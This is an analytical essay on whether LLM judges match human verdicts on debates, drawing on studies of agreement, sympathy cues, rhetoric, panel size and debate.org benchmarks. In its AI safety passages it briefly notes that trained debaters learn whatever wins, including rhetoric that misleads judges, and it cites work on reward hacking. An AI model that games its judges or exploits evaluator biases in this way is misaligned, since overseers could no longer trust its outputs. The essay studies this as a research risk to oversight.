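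The six models agreed much less well with the annotators. They scored between 0.51 and 0.64 on F1, a combined measure of accuracy, while a baseline that in effect passed every reply scored 0.67. Annotators passed about 24% of all replies for accuracy and support, so a judge picking replies at random would be right about 24% of those it passed. The models were right about only 15% to 18%. They tended to pass the replies that the annotators failed, which random error can't explain.

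This is good evidence of a systematic difference, though the difference may be narrow. Annotators gave every reply from the organizers' own simple debating system a passing mark for accuracy and support, but did so for at most 31% of the replies from any of the six systems built on large models. The LLM judges rated the large models' replies higher. Much of the reversal may therefore come from a disagreement about one unusual system.

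The annotators may also have followed rules that the models weren't given. In one debate, the user argued that the Earth is round, and GPT-4.1 agreed when it should have argued against this. The annotators failed its reply on all four qualities, but all six models passed it on all four. A model told explicitly that debaters must oppose the user might have failed it too. To show a difference in standards, researchers would have to give the annotators and models the same written definitions and find the same reversal among several debaters.

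Other kinds of grading raise the same difficulty. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors made by a different kind of automatic grader. The paper lists possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading, conventions that the human graders never wrote down and disagreement among those graders, but concludes that its data can't separate them. A shared prompt is another possible cause. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent when all of them received the same prompt. Before concluding that models share a standard, a study should therefore vary the wording of the instructions as well as the models.

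### The same observations with different priorities

Judges can disagree because they notice different things or care about different things. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes. They gave 50,013 pairs of chatbot answers to 21 models, including the 2026 models Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model picked the better answer in every pair. In separate prompts, it judged which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, humour and factual accuracy.

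Cao and colleagues found that when models picked different winners, they still chose the same answer as having more of an attribute 85.9% of the time. This figure leaves out two small models that mostly picked whichever answer came second. For example, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts. All 19 rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reply rated the first more insightful.

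The 85.9% figure counts only comparisons where each model's reply stayed the same after the answers swapped places. Without this filter, models agreed about as often on attributes (76.5%) as on winners (76.7%). Agreement was also much lower on some important attributes. When models chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time. The observations that models share are mostly about obvious differences between the answers.

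Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute by finding the weights that best predicted its choice of winner. They did this separately on two halves of the data. Each model's weights were nearly the same in both halves (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99), but the average correlation between different models' weights was only 0.61. This comparison can distinguish judges with different standards from judges that are just inconsistent, and here it suggests that the models don't share a single standard. Even within Google's Gemma family, Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness.

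The comparison with people is much smaller. Seven people judged 23 pairs, 21 of which Cao and colleagues had chosen because the models disagreed about them. The human and model majorities matched on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons but on only 13 of the 22 pairs where people had a majority winner. People and models seem to judge the attributes alike, but the lower agreement on winners is only weak evidence that they weigh those attributes differently. The models' votes on these pairs were sometimes split 11 to 10, and matching such a thin majority is close to chance.

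One pair of answers shows what a difference in priorities would look like. A user greets the chatbot as Obi-Wan Kenobi, the *Star Wars* character. One answer plays along, and the other explains that it is an AI. People and models agreed that the first was more creative and the second more open about its limits. All six people who chose a winner preferred the first, while the models split, with 12 preferring the second and 9 the first.

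Stronger evidence comes from an attempt to correct the models. Cao and colleagues kept each model's attribute comparisons but replaced its weights with ones learned from the reference answers in each dataset. On pairs held back for testing, average agreement with the reference answers rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Without one dataset where the gain was unusually large, the improvement was still about four points. Noise alone in the reference answers could not produce this gain, because the method would have had nothing to learn from it. But some of the gain may not come from better weights, since the new method also combines 174 separate readings of each pair, which should smooth out some of the model's own inconsistency.

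Only nine of the 17 datasets use human preferences, and none consists of debates, but the method would suit them well. Researchers could learn one set of weights from a human panel's majority verdicts and another from a model's verdicts, then test whether the two sets differ in the same way on new debates and with a new panel.

### Sympathy for a defendant

An experiment can test a single cue more directly by changing only that cue. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to repeat an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The precedent supported either upholding the conviction or overturning it. The defendant was either sympathetic (he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation) or unsympathetic (he mocked the court). His character was meant to have no legal bearing on the appeal. GPT-4o decided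 each of the four versions 25 times.

The federal judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unsympathetic man's conviction than the sympathetic man's, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 61 points. GPT-4o showed no significant effect of sympathy and mostly followed precedent. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when precedent supported convicting the sympathetic man. GPT-4o upheld his conviction all 25 times, but only 40% of the judges did. Unlike the Reddit study and the chatbot comparisons, this experiment can identify why a model went against a human majority.

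But the sympathetic defendant did not sway 91 law students either. Their decisions were closer to GPT-4o's than to the federal judges', so the experienced judges differed from both the students and the model. Comparing GPT-4o only with the students would have made it seem to agree well with people.

Newer models gave mixed results. Llama 4 Scout, from 2025, responded to sympathy, as did GPT-4.1 at one of two randomness settings. Gemini 3 Pro did not, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at one setting was harder on the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues because it read summaries of the longest documents. By their own description, though, the details about the defendant's character appear in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, and GPT-4o received both in full.

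Instructions did little to make GPT-4o decide as the federal judges had. It still did not respond to sympathy when told that real judges do. When Posner and Saran asked it how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 17 or 18 for every version of the case. It did respond to sympathy when they asked it, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right, but by their account it endorsed the sympathetic man's conviction more often, the reverse of what the federal judges did.

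This evidence comes from one case, with an average of about eight federal judges for each version. Those judges also upheld the sympathetic man's conviction more often when precedent favoured overturning it, an odd result that suggests chance played some part. GPT-4o's 100 decisions don't make up for the small number of people, because they show only how consistently one model answers. A convincing test would add and remove the same cue in many debates, with human panels large enough that a second panel would give the same majority. If the majority changed with the cue each time and the model's verdict didn't, people and the model would be applying different standards.

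## The view that the majority is the wrong standard

In the war crimes appeal, the law gave the judges no reason to consider whether the defendant was likeable. His character apparently influenced the federal judges' decisions but not GPT-4o's. A test of agreement counts that difference as the model's error, but it could just as well be counted as the judges' error. Some researchers therefore reject the majority as a standard. In their view, a judge should determine which side is right, and a majority verdict only shows what an audience thinks.

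### A stand-in for people or an arbiter of truth

Researchers use model judges either as stand-ins, which predict what people would say about a debate, or as arbiters, which decide which side is correct regardless of what people would say. Suppose a panel's majority is right in 70 of 100 debates that have a ground truth. A perfect stand-in would agree with the majority in all 100 debates and so be wrong in 30. A perfect arbiter would agree with the majority in only 70, a rate that would be poor for a stand-in.

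The case for an arbiter is strongest in AI safety, where the debaters learn whatever wins. If people are swayed by long speeches and the judge copies people, the debaters will learn to make long speeches. Raising the judge's agreement with people makes this worse, because the judge also copies their errors.

Some researchers need a model that can stand in for human judges because they want to know whether people can judge debates between AI systems, or whether a certain debate format protects people from misleading rhetoric. The model has to make the same mistakes people make, because one that was immune to rhetoric would make a dangerous format look safe.

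A Google DeepMind researcher described this use of model judges in an online discussion of the company's debate experiments. The team was training models to be better proxies for human judges, to speed up its research. It expected to use human judges when aligning a real model, meaning training it to behave as intended, and would want "significantly more validation" of model judges before relying on them for that. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, have since trained a Google model through debates judged by a weaker model, and they checked that judge against known answers to mathematics problems, not against human verdicts.

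Testing for correctness is the right check for a model that serves as an arbiter, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can stand in for people. *Metric Match* (2026) mentions both kinds of check: many studies compare a model with people to decide whether it can serve as their proxy, while the JudgeBench benchmark tests for objective correctness because people's stylistic preferences may mislead a judge. A single model can be both a good arbiter and a good proxy only where people are usually right.

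### Four detective stories with known culprits

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway an audience regardless of the truth. They used four short detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and each gave three speeches. The researchers then had only one side's later speeches rewritten to give that side a rhetorical advantage, such as greater length or more technical-sounding language. They applied four such techniques to each side, each in two versions. With one unaltered debate, that makes 17 debates per story and 68 in all.

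Each of 369 people read one debate and said who was guilty, and those who were right earned a small bonus. The rhetorical advantage shifted their choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that had it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, since only about 75 people saw each technique.

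A shift of this size can change the audience's majority only if the audience would otherwise have split more evenly than about 59 to 41. But debaters trained on the verdicts of individual people would gain from the shift in every debate.

There is reason to treat the 8.6 points with caution, because Liu and colleagues used models to screen the altered debates. Before recruiting anyone, they showed each debate to six models, ranging from GPT-4.1 Mini, released in 2025, to GPT-5.4, released in 2026. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the favoured side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The same techniques might therefore have less effect in ordinary use, where debates aren't selected this way. The screening also prevents a fair comparison of how easily people and models are swayed, because every altered debate had to sway at least one model.

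In the raw percentages, the techniques helped side B a good deal but side A not at all. Readers chose side A 71% of the time when neither side had the advantage, 67% when side A had it, and 50% when side B had it. Only 72 people read the unaltered debates, so this difference could be chance. The confidence interval accounts for the number of people but not for the use of only four stories.

Making speeches longer had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but this technique wasn't empty rhetoric. The longer speeches included an extra relevant reason, supported by facts from the story. The readers saw only the debate, not the story, so it was fairly sensible of them to give that reason some weight.

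After reading an altered debate, 30% of people could identify the side that had used the rhetorical technique. They chose that side less often than other readers did (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate. That side was accusing the real culprit in half of the debates, so discounting its case was as likely to hurt as to help. A model that ignores style may likewise be harder to manipulate but still be a poor judge.

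Liu and colleagues planned to compare human and model verdicts but left that analysis out. They published the six models' verdicts on all 68 debates, so a rough comparison is possible. The human figures below cover the 242 people whose written explanations the team analysed.

| What went missing | People who named the culprit | Model verdicts that named the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| A quarterback | 72% | 51% |
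| A necklace | 66% | 34% |
| A trophy | 51% | 71% |
| A briefcase | 29% | 56% |

People and models were both right about 53% of the time overall, but on different stories. Most people were right about the necklace and most model verdicts were wrong, while the reverse was true for the briefcase. A test of agreement with the majority would penalise the models on both stories, even though they were right more often than people about the briefcase. Some of this contrast may come from speaking order, since people tended to favour the first speaker, who accused the culprit only in the first two stories.

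The briefcase story also shows why a larger panel doesn't solve the problem. Adding readers brings the panel's majority closer to the audience's majority, which helps only if the audience is right. If each reader independently has a 72% chance of naming the culprit, as in the quarterback story, the majority of fifteen readers will be right about 97% of the time. If each has a 29% chance, the majority will be right about 4% of the time, and a model trained to match it would consistently learn the wrong answer.

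### Judges who start from different places

People who begin with a wrong answer may abandon it after hearing both sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They used 100 questions about science and technology and wrote one true and one false statement for each. For a question about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned such flights, and the false one was that it paid for research and then lost interest. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

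Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half of the people held a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The five experiments involved 507 people, but the main result comes from 92 of them, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of the 92 switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. In a separate group of 80 people, consultancy changed accuracy only slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

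This is good news for human judges, but their final accuracy of 57.6%, in a sample of 92 people, was not reliably better than guessing. Those who began with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after the debate.

The model judges ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5.2, released in late 2025.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Change in number of errors |
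|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 28% fewer |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 37% fewer |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% fewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 6% more |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 11% more |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 43% more |

Only the improvements for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, not the decline for Claude Sonnet 4. Three small open models all did worse after the debate, and one of them, Google's Gemma-3-4B, fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

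The title of the paper claims that people correct themselves and weaker models do not, but this is hard to establish because people and models started at different levels of accuracy. GPT-5.2 started at 84.9%, so even a perfect score would have been a gain of only 15.1 points, less than the 16.3 points people gained. It removed a somewhat larger share of its errors than people did. Claude Sonnet 4 is better evidence for the claim, since it had room to improve and apparently got worse, but it was still right more often after the debate than people were.

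Carro and colleagues also tried to give the models a starting point closer to people's by instructing each one to hold either the true or the false general belief. This brought accuracy before the debate down to between 50% and 54%. The debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, both significant gains, while the other three models hardly changed. But the researchers had told each model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to its error may just have been following the instruction to answer from its assigned view, so this version tests role-play as much as judgment.

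The five larger models chose the right statement at least 85% of the time before reading any of the debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. This also makes an arbiter harder to test, because a judge that can already answer the question can score well without using the debate. In AI safety, debate is meant to settle questions that the judge cannot answer alone, so accuracy is informative only on such questions or when it can be compared with a score from before the debate.

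### Counting votes by confidence

One response to the objection to majorities is to keep human judges but weight their votes by confidence. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The members never met, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards. With a simple majority vote, the share of groups that were right rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any arrangement with human judges.

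The advantage of weighting is small, since the difference between 62.5% and 65.3% is two groups out of 72. It also depends on confident people being right more often. In a larger pool of participants from the same study, 61% of all answers after the debate were correct, compared with 74% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Liu and colleagues did not find this pattern in the detective debates, where the most confident people were right less than half the time, and weighting their votes more heavily would not have helped.

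A group's membership mattered far more than the voting rule. With the same kind of debates and weighted voting, groups in which most members initially held the true general belief were right 86% of the time after the debate, compared with 44% for groups in which most initially held the false belief. Whether a model that matched the majority perfectly would be a good arbiter therefore depends on the audience.

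### More accuracy without more agreement

Carro and colleagues reported how often people and models were right, but not how often they gave the same verdict on the same debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues measured both in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, argued both sides and cited sources. After quality checks, 448 debates remained, each judged by one person.

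GPT-4o then judged the same claims both with ordinary instructions and with a persona, a description of one of the participants that included their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Personas can also represent a particular audience, and Rahman and colleagues intended them to make the model judge more as people do.

| Judge | Correct | Same verdict as the person |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.1% | not applicable |
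| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o with a persona | 78.5% | 66.1% |
| A judge that is always right (calculated) | 100% | 70.1% |

With a persona, GPT-4o was correct roughly nine percentage points more often than without one, and more often than the people it was imitating. Its agreement with those people fell slightly, from 67.9% to 66.1%, but chance could easily produce a difference that small over a few hundred debates.

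The last row is derived from the first, not reported in the study. A judge that is always right agrees with people exactly when they are right, which is 70.1% of the time. The three agreement rates are within four points of each other, while accuracy ranges from 70% to 100%. The agreement rates alone therefore don't show which judge to trust on a question of fact.

It is also possible to estimate how many of the people's errors each model shared. With only two possible answers, the share of debates in which both are wrong is:

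both wrong = (agreement + 1 − people's accuracy − model's accuracy) / 2

Without a persona, this gives (0.679 + 1 − 0.701 − 0.698) / 2 = 0.14. People were wrong in about 30% of debates, so GPT-4o repeated nearly half of their errors. With a persona, the result is about 0.09, and GPT-4o repeated roughly 30% of people's errors. It also agreed with people slightly more often when they were right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so total agreement barely changed. The calculation assumes that the accuracy and agreement figures cover the same debates. Accuracy was highest when the debaters knew the judge's persona and could adapt to it, but it was almost as high (77.3%) when they did not know it.

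The persona made GPT-4o more accurate but no better at matching human judgments, whereas an instruction to imitate people would be expected to do the opposite. Nobody has a convincing explanation for this. It is unlikely to be a general rule, because accuracy before the debate fell by about 30 to 40 points when Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs to their models, and Rahman and colleagues' personas did raise agreement with humans in consultancy, from 52.2% to 64.7%.

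These rates measure how often GPT-4o agreed with individual participants, not with a majority. The study also doesn't report how often two participants agreed with each other, which might also be about 68%.

### Training a judge on answers or on human reasoning

An older experiment suggests that the choice of standard also matters in training. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read and quote the story, but the judge could not read it and so was unlikely to know the answer beforehand. Without help, people were right 60% of the time and model judges 48%. After a debate, people were right 88% of the time and the best model judge, GPT-4-Turbo from 2023, 76%.

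Khan and colleagues then tried to improve a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, by training it on 569 examples from earlier debates between people. Training it to give only the correct answer raised its accuracy on new debates to about that of Claude 2.1, a stronger model at the time, but training it to imitate human judges' written reasoning lowered its accuracy. They suspected that careful deliberation was hard for such models, and that copying the form of human reasoning interfered with learning to deliberate.

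The result is weak evidence for the view that a judge should learn from the truth rather than from people. The two kinds of training differed in form as well as content, since one taught the model to produce a single letter and the other taught it to produce a passage of reasoning. A cleaner comparison would have trained one copy on the correct letters and another on the letters that people chose. The judge that learned human reasoning may also have become a better stand-in for human judges, but Khan and colleagues measured only accuracy. All the models are long out of date.

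In this study, people judged the debates correctly more often than any model did, so a model that matched their verdicts perfectly would have been more accurate than the models tested. In Carro and colleagues' study, two years later, the larger models were more accurate than people both before and after the debate. The tasks differed, and the later models probably knew many of the answers already, so this comparison alone cannot show that models have become better than people at judging debates. But it does mean that human verdicts can be a good guide to the truth on some questions and a poor one on others.

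Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their answers, so their judges were not a typical audience either. This points to a middle position, in which a model imitates only people who judge well. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people checking AI answers, suggests training models to mimic the most successful human judges to get better feedback for later models. Such a model could be more accurate than one that copies everyone, but it would be a worse stand-in for the general public because it would no longer reproduce the public's mistakes.

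Someone still has to decide who judges well. Researchers can check people's verdicts on detective stories or COVID-19 claims against known answers, but they can't do this for a debate on whether cities should ban cars. Carro and colleagues avoided politically divisive topics partly for this reason. Anyone who says that the majority picked the wrong winner of the car debate must appeal to some other standard, such as the verdict of experienced debate judges. That replaces one human audience with a smaller and more skilled one, and a model that matches its verdicts is still a stand-in for a human audience.

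## How much agreement a divided audience allows

Suppose a model agrees with the majority of a panel drawn from some audience on 72% of debates. Whether that is high or low depends on how evenly the audience splits. If nine in ten people favour the same side in every debate, the model has done badly. If only six in ten do, and each panel has five members, even a judge that always picked the side most of the audience favours would score below 72% on average. Some of the dispute over whether models match people comes from comparing agreement rates whose highest achievable averages are very different.

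### The limit set by a small panel

Call p the share of the audience that favours the more popular side of a debate. A random voter agrees with the audience's majority with probability p. Two random voters agree with each other if both favour the popular side or both favour the other one:

P(two voters agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

If a share p = 0.6 of the audience votes for one side, a randomly chosen voter matches the majority 60% of the time, and two randomly chosen voters match each other 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time. The gap between these rates is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when the audience splits 75 to 25.

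A panel's majority can also differ from the audience's. With p = 0.6 and five readers, the chance that at least three of them favour the popular side is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The three terms cover votes of 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0. A judge that always named the audience's majority would therefore agree with the panel's majority only 68.3% of the time. This is the ceiling on any judge's expected agreement, because a judge can't tell from the transcript which five people read it.

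| Audience split | One voter matches the audience's majority | Two voters match | Ceiling, panel of five | Ceiling, panel of fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 50.5% | 59.3% | 65.4% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 52% | 68.3% | 78.7% |
| 70 to 30 | 70% | 58% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 68% | 94.2% | 99.6% |
| 90 to 10 | 90% | 82% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |

The table assumes that the readers are a random sample of the audience and vote independently. If they discuss the debate first, or all come from one online community, each extra reader adds less information. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests how much this can matter, though its nine judges were models. If the models' errors had been independent, their majority should have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72.0% of the time.

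Researchers sometimes know how often pairs of people agree but not how the audience splits. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives a limit on people's accuracy for that case. Two people who both give the right answer must agree, so the average person in a large group can't be right more often than the square root of the pairwise agreement rate. If pairs agree 52% of the time, the limit is 72%. This bound is loose, since a 60–40 split produces that same 52% agreement, and at most 60% of that audience can be right.

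### Benchmarks that mix clear and close debates

Real benchmarks contain both clear and close debates, so the average vote share isn't enough to work out the ceiling. Suppose the audience splits 90 to 10 on half of the debates and 55 to 45 on the other half, with five readers for each debate. The ceiling is 99.1% on the clear debates and 59.3% on the close ones, or about 79% overall. The more popular side's average vote share is 72.5%, but if every debate had split 72.5 to 27.5, the ceiling would be 87%.

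Two judges who make different kinds of errors can get nearly the same score on this benchmark. Judge C names the audience's majority in every clear debate and picks at random in the close ones. Judge D names the audience's majority in every close debate but gets one clear debate in ten wrong. Judge C agrees with the panels' majorities 75% of the time and Judge D 74%. By Resnick and colleagues' reasoning, Judge D's errors are more serious, but the overall rates don't show this.

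### Correcting for panel noise

A researcher who knows how reliable the panels are can estimate how often a judge names the audience's majority. Call that rate a, and let r be the chance that a panel's majority is the same as the audience's. The judge and the panel agree when both match the audience's majority or both miss it:

observed agreement = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

Solving for a gives

a = (observed + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

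Take an observed rate of 0.72, which is what Bamberger and colleagues found for GPT-5-mini, and suppose that r is 0.85. Then a = 0.57 / 0.70, or about 0.81. (The value of r is invented. The panels in that study were large, so the true r was probably higher and the correction smaller.)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version of this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The paper treats human answers as the truth and the model as the imperfect test. Here the panel is the imperfect test, used to estimate how often the model is right about the audience.

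To find r, a researcher can recruit two separate panels in the same way and see how often their majorities agree. If r is the same for every debate, that rate should be r² + (1 − r)², by the same reasoning as for two voters. If the panels agreed 74.5% of the time, for example, r would be 0.85.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 2r − 1 magnifies every error. With 200 debates, an observed rate of 72% has a margin of error of about 6 points. The correction raises that margin to about 9 points, even if r is known exactly. When r is 0.6, the denominator is only 0.2, so an error of one point becomes five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the general formula can severely amplify bias when its denominator is small.

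A more serious problem is that the formula assumes independence, meaning that the judge is equally likely to miss the audience's majority whether or not the panel missed it. In practice, both tend to miss it on close debates. On the mixed benchmark, where r averages 0.79, the formula gives 92% for both Judge C and Judge D, but the true figures are 75% for C and 95% for D. Applying the formula separately to the clear and close debates gives the right answer for both judges.

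Even a perfect correction for noise recovers only the majority view of the audience that the panel came from. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared scores that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, gave to 1,600 news summaries with two sets of human ratings. The model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with experts' ratings and 0.04 with those of crowdworkers, who are people paid for small online tasks. Both panels' averages were reliable, so correcting for noise would not have removed this difference.

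### Sorting items by how much people disagree

Separating clear items from contested ones, as Elangovan and colleagues did, can create a false result. Researchers usually identify the contested items from the same ratings they use to measure human agreement. Human agreement on those items will then appear low because the items were chosen for low agreement. The model's ratings weren't used to sort the items, so its score isn't lowered in the same way.

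*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with human ratings of software texts. GPT-4-turbo, a 2023 model, seemed to do much better than people on contested summaries of computer code. So He and colleagues put one of the three human raters in the model's place, called a summary contested if the other two disagreed about it, and compared the third rater with those two. The third rater exceeded the human baseline by 0.48 in Krippendorff's alpha on summaries of Java code and by 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo exceeded it by less on the same summaries, 0.26 and 0.30, so its results are no evidence that it judges better than people.

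With more raters, some can sort the items by how contested they are while others score them. He and colleagues did this for programmers' notes explaining their changes, each rated by six people. They also compared both GPT-4 and each person with the median of other raters. GPT-4's apparent lead on the contested notes shrank from 0.24 to 0.03.

Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, leading models of 2026, showed no consistent improvement. On how well a note describes the change, their alphas with the human median were 0.45 to 0.54, compared with 0.65 for a person. On the code summaries where all three people gave the same score for content, the models' alphas were only 0.52 to 0.68. A divided audience can't explain those disagreements, but some of them may come from scores that are uniformly too low, which would not change the winner of a debate.

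### Two 2024 studies of the same website

The effect of close votes is easiest to see by comparing two studies of debate.org, a now-closed website where members debated in writing and other members voted. Voters answered several questions, and both studies used the one about which side had made the more convincing arguments. The models in these studies are long out of date, so the results don't show how well current judges perform.

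Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, gave 1,500 debates to gpt-4-1106-preview, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, which agreed with the majority of voters on 86.2% of them. Two of the researchers each judged 75 debates without help and agreed with the majority on 77.3% and 78.7%. Always picking the last speaker as the winner, without reading the debate, matched the majority 67.5% of the time.

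The evidence is thin for the conclusion in the paper's abstract that the models outperform humans. On the 75 debates that the two researchers judged, GPT-4 scored 63 (84.0%) and the researchers scored 58 and 59, a difference that could easily be luck. The 86.2% is also the highest of four results with different labels for the two sides, and the lowest was 79.7%.

In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) on 833 political debates. It agreed with the voters' majority 60.5% of the time, about the same as the 60.7% they report for an individual voter.

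| | With a margin filter | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's agreement with the majority | 86.2% | 60.5% |
| GPT-3.5's agreement (same version in both) | 82.0% | 42.7% |
| Human baseline | 77–79%, two researchers | 60.7%, the site's own voters |
| GPT-4 version | November 2023 | June 2023 |
| Votes required | A lead of more than two votes | At least three votes, any margin |
| Possible answers | Pro or Con | Pro, Con or Tie |
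| Voters counted | All | Those with nearly complete profiles |
| Topics | Any | Politics only |
| Length | Three to five rounds | At least two rounds, with late rounds cut from long debates |
| Other exclusions | Forfeited debates | Very short or one-sided debates, and joke debates |
| Prompt | Plain transcript | Transcript with a rewritten motion and the debate's date |

The human baseline of 60.7% is hard to interpret because Rescala and colleagues describe it in two ways. They describe it in one place as the share of voters who agreed with the majority, which includes each voter's own vote, and in another as each voter's agreement with the remaining votes. The difference is large in small panels. If five voters are drawn at random from an audience split 60 to 40, a voter agrees with the majority 70% of the time on average when their own vote counts towards it. The figure falls to 53% when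 their vote is excluded and ties among the other four are broken at random.

GPT-4's verdict did not count toward the majority it had to match. If each voter's own vote did count toward the majority in the 60.7% figure, GPT-4 did better than a typical voter. If it didn't, GPT-4 did about as well. Either way, its 60.5% is better than it looks next to 86.2%.

### How much of the gap the margin filter explains

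A margin filter keeps only the debates that one side won clearly. It removes many debates that closely divide the audience, and in the remaining debates the panel's majority is more likely to match the audience's. Both effects raise every judge's score.

The mixed benchmark shows how large they can be. Suppose six people vote on each debate, close to the average in Rescala and colleagues' study, and neither the perfect judge nor the ordinary reader ever answers "tie".

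| Debates included | Share of debates kept | Perfect judge | Ordinary reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of 5–1 or 6–0 only | 56% | 94% | 82% |
| All except 3–3 votes | 84% | 85% | 74% |
| All, with 3–3 votes counted as ties | 100% | 71% | 62% |

Each judge is equally good in every row. Dropping the margin filter lowers their scores by 8 or 9 points, and counting even votes as ties lowers them by another 12 to 14. Together, the two changes lower the perfect judge's score by 23 points and the reader's by 20. GPT-4's scores in the two real studies differ by 26 points, and the human baselines differ by 17 or 18. The filter and the ties could therefore explain most of GPT-4's gap, and the filter alone perhaps a third. But the mix of debates in this example is invented, so the example shows only that this kind of explanation is plausible.

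GPT-3.5's drop is harder to explain. Both studies used the same version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, but its agreement fell from 82.0% to 42.7%. In the invented benchmark, a reader who scored 82% with the filter would still score 62% without it, so something besides the filter must have lowered GPT-3.5's score. It may have answered "tie" too often, or the prompt may have suited it badly. Liu, Liu and He found that just changing the labels of the two sides to 1 and −1 lowered its score from 82.0% to 72.1%.

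Rescala and colleagues also shortened long debates by cutting rounds from the end, while the site's voters could read the whole exchange. The last speaker usually won on that site, so the missing rounds may have affected GPT-4's judgments. All the debates were political, and voters may have favoured the side they already agreed with, which a model can't predict from the transcript.

The filter also doesn't explain why GPT-4 did slightly better than the two researchers in the study by Liu, Liu and He, because all three judged the same filtered debates. A cheap experiment would settle much of this. One model could judge a single set of debates, with results reported for each winning margin, both with and without ties.

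Filtering out debates without a clear winner is reasonable for testing whether a model recognises a clear win. The result gives no information about the excluded debates, so a high score should not be reported as the model's agreement with audiences in general.

### Newer models and the risk of leaked votes

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, also used debates from debate.org, but with newer open models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B). They turned 5,376 debates on politics and economics into conversations in which the model replied to both debaters throughout. The models preferred the winner of the original vote in 56.9% of cases, a rate the paper describes as only modestly above chance.

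This is much lower than GPT-4's 86.2% in 2024, but it doesn't show that models have become worse judges. The models were taking part in a discussion and hadn't been asked to judge the debate as a whole, and there was no margin filter to exclude close votes. Close votes probably don't explain the whole difference, because the models' preferences followed politics more strongly than the human votes did. The models preferred left-wing debaters in 61% of the comparisons involving those debaters, and right-wing debaters in 33% of theirs.

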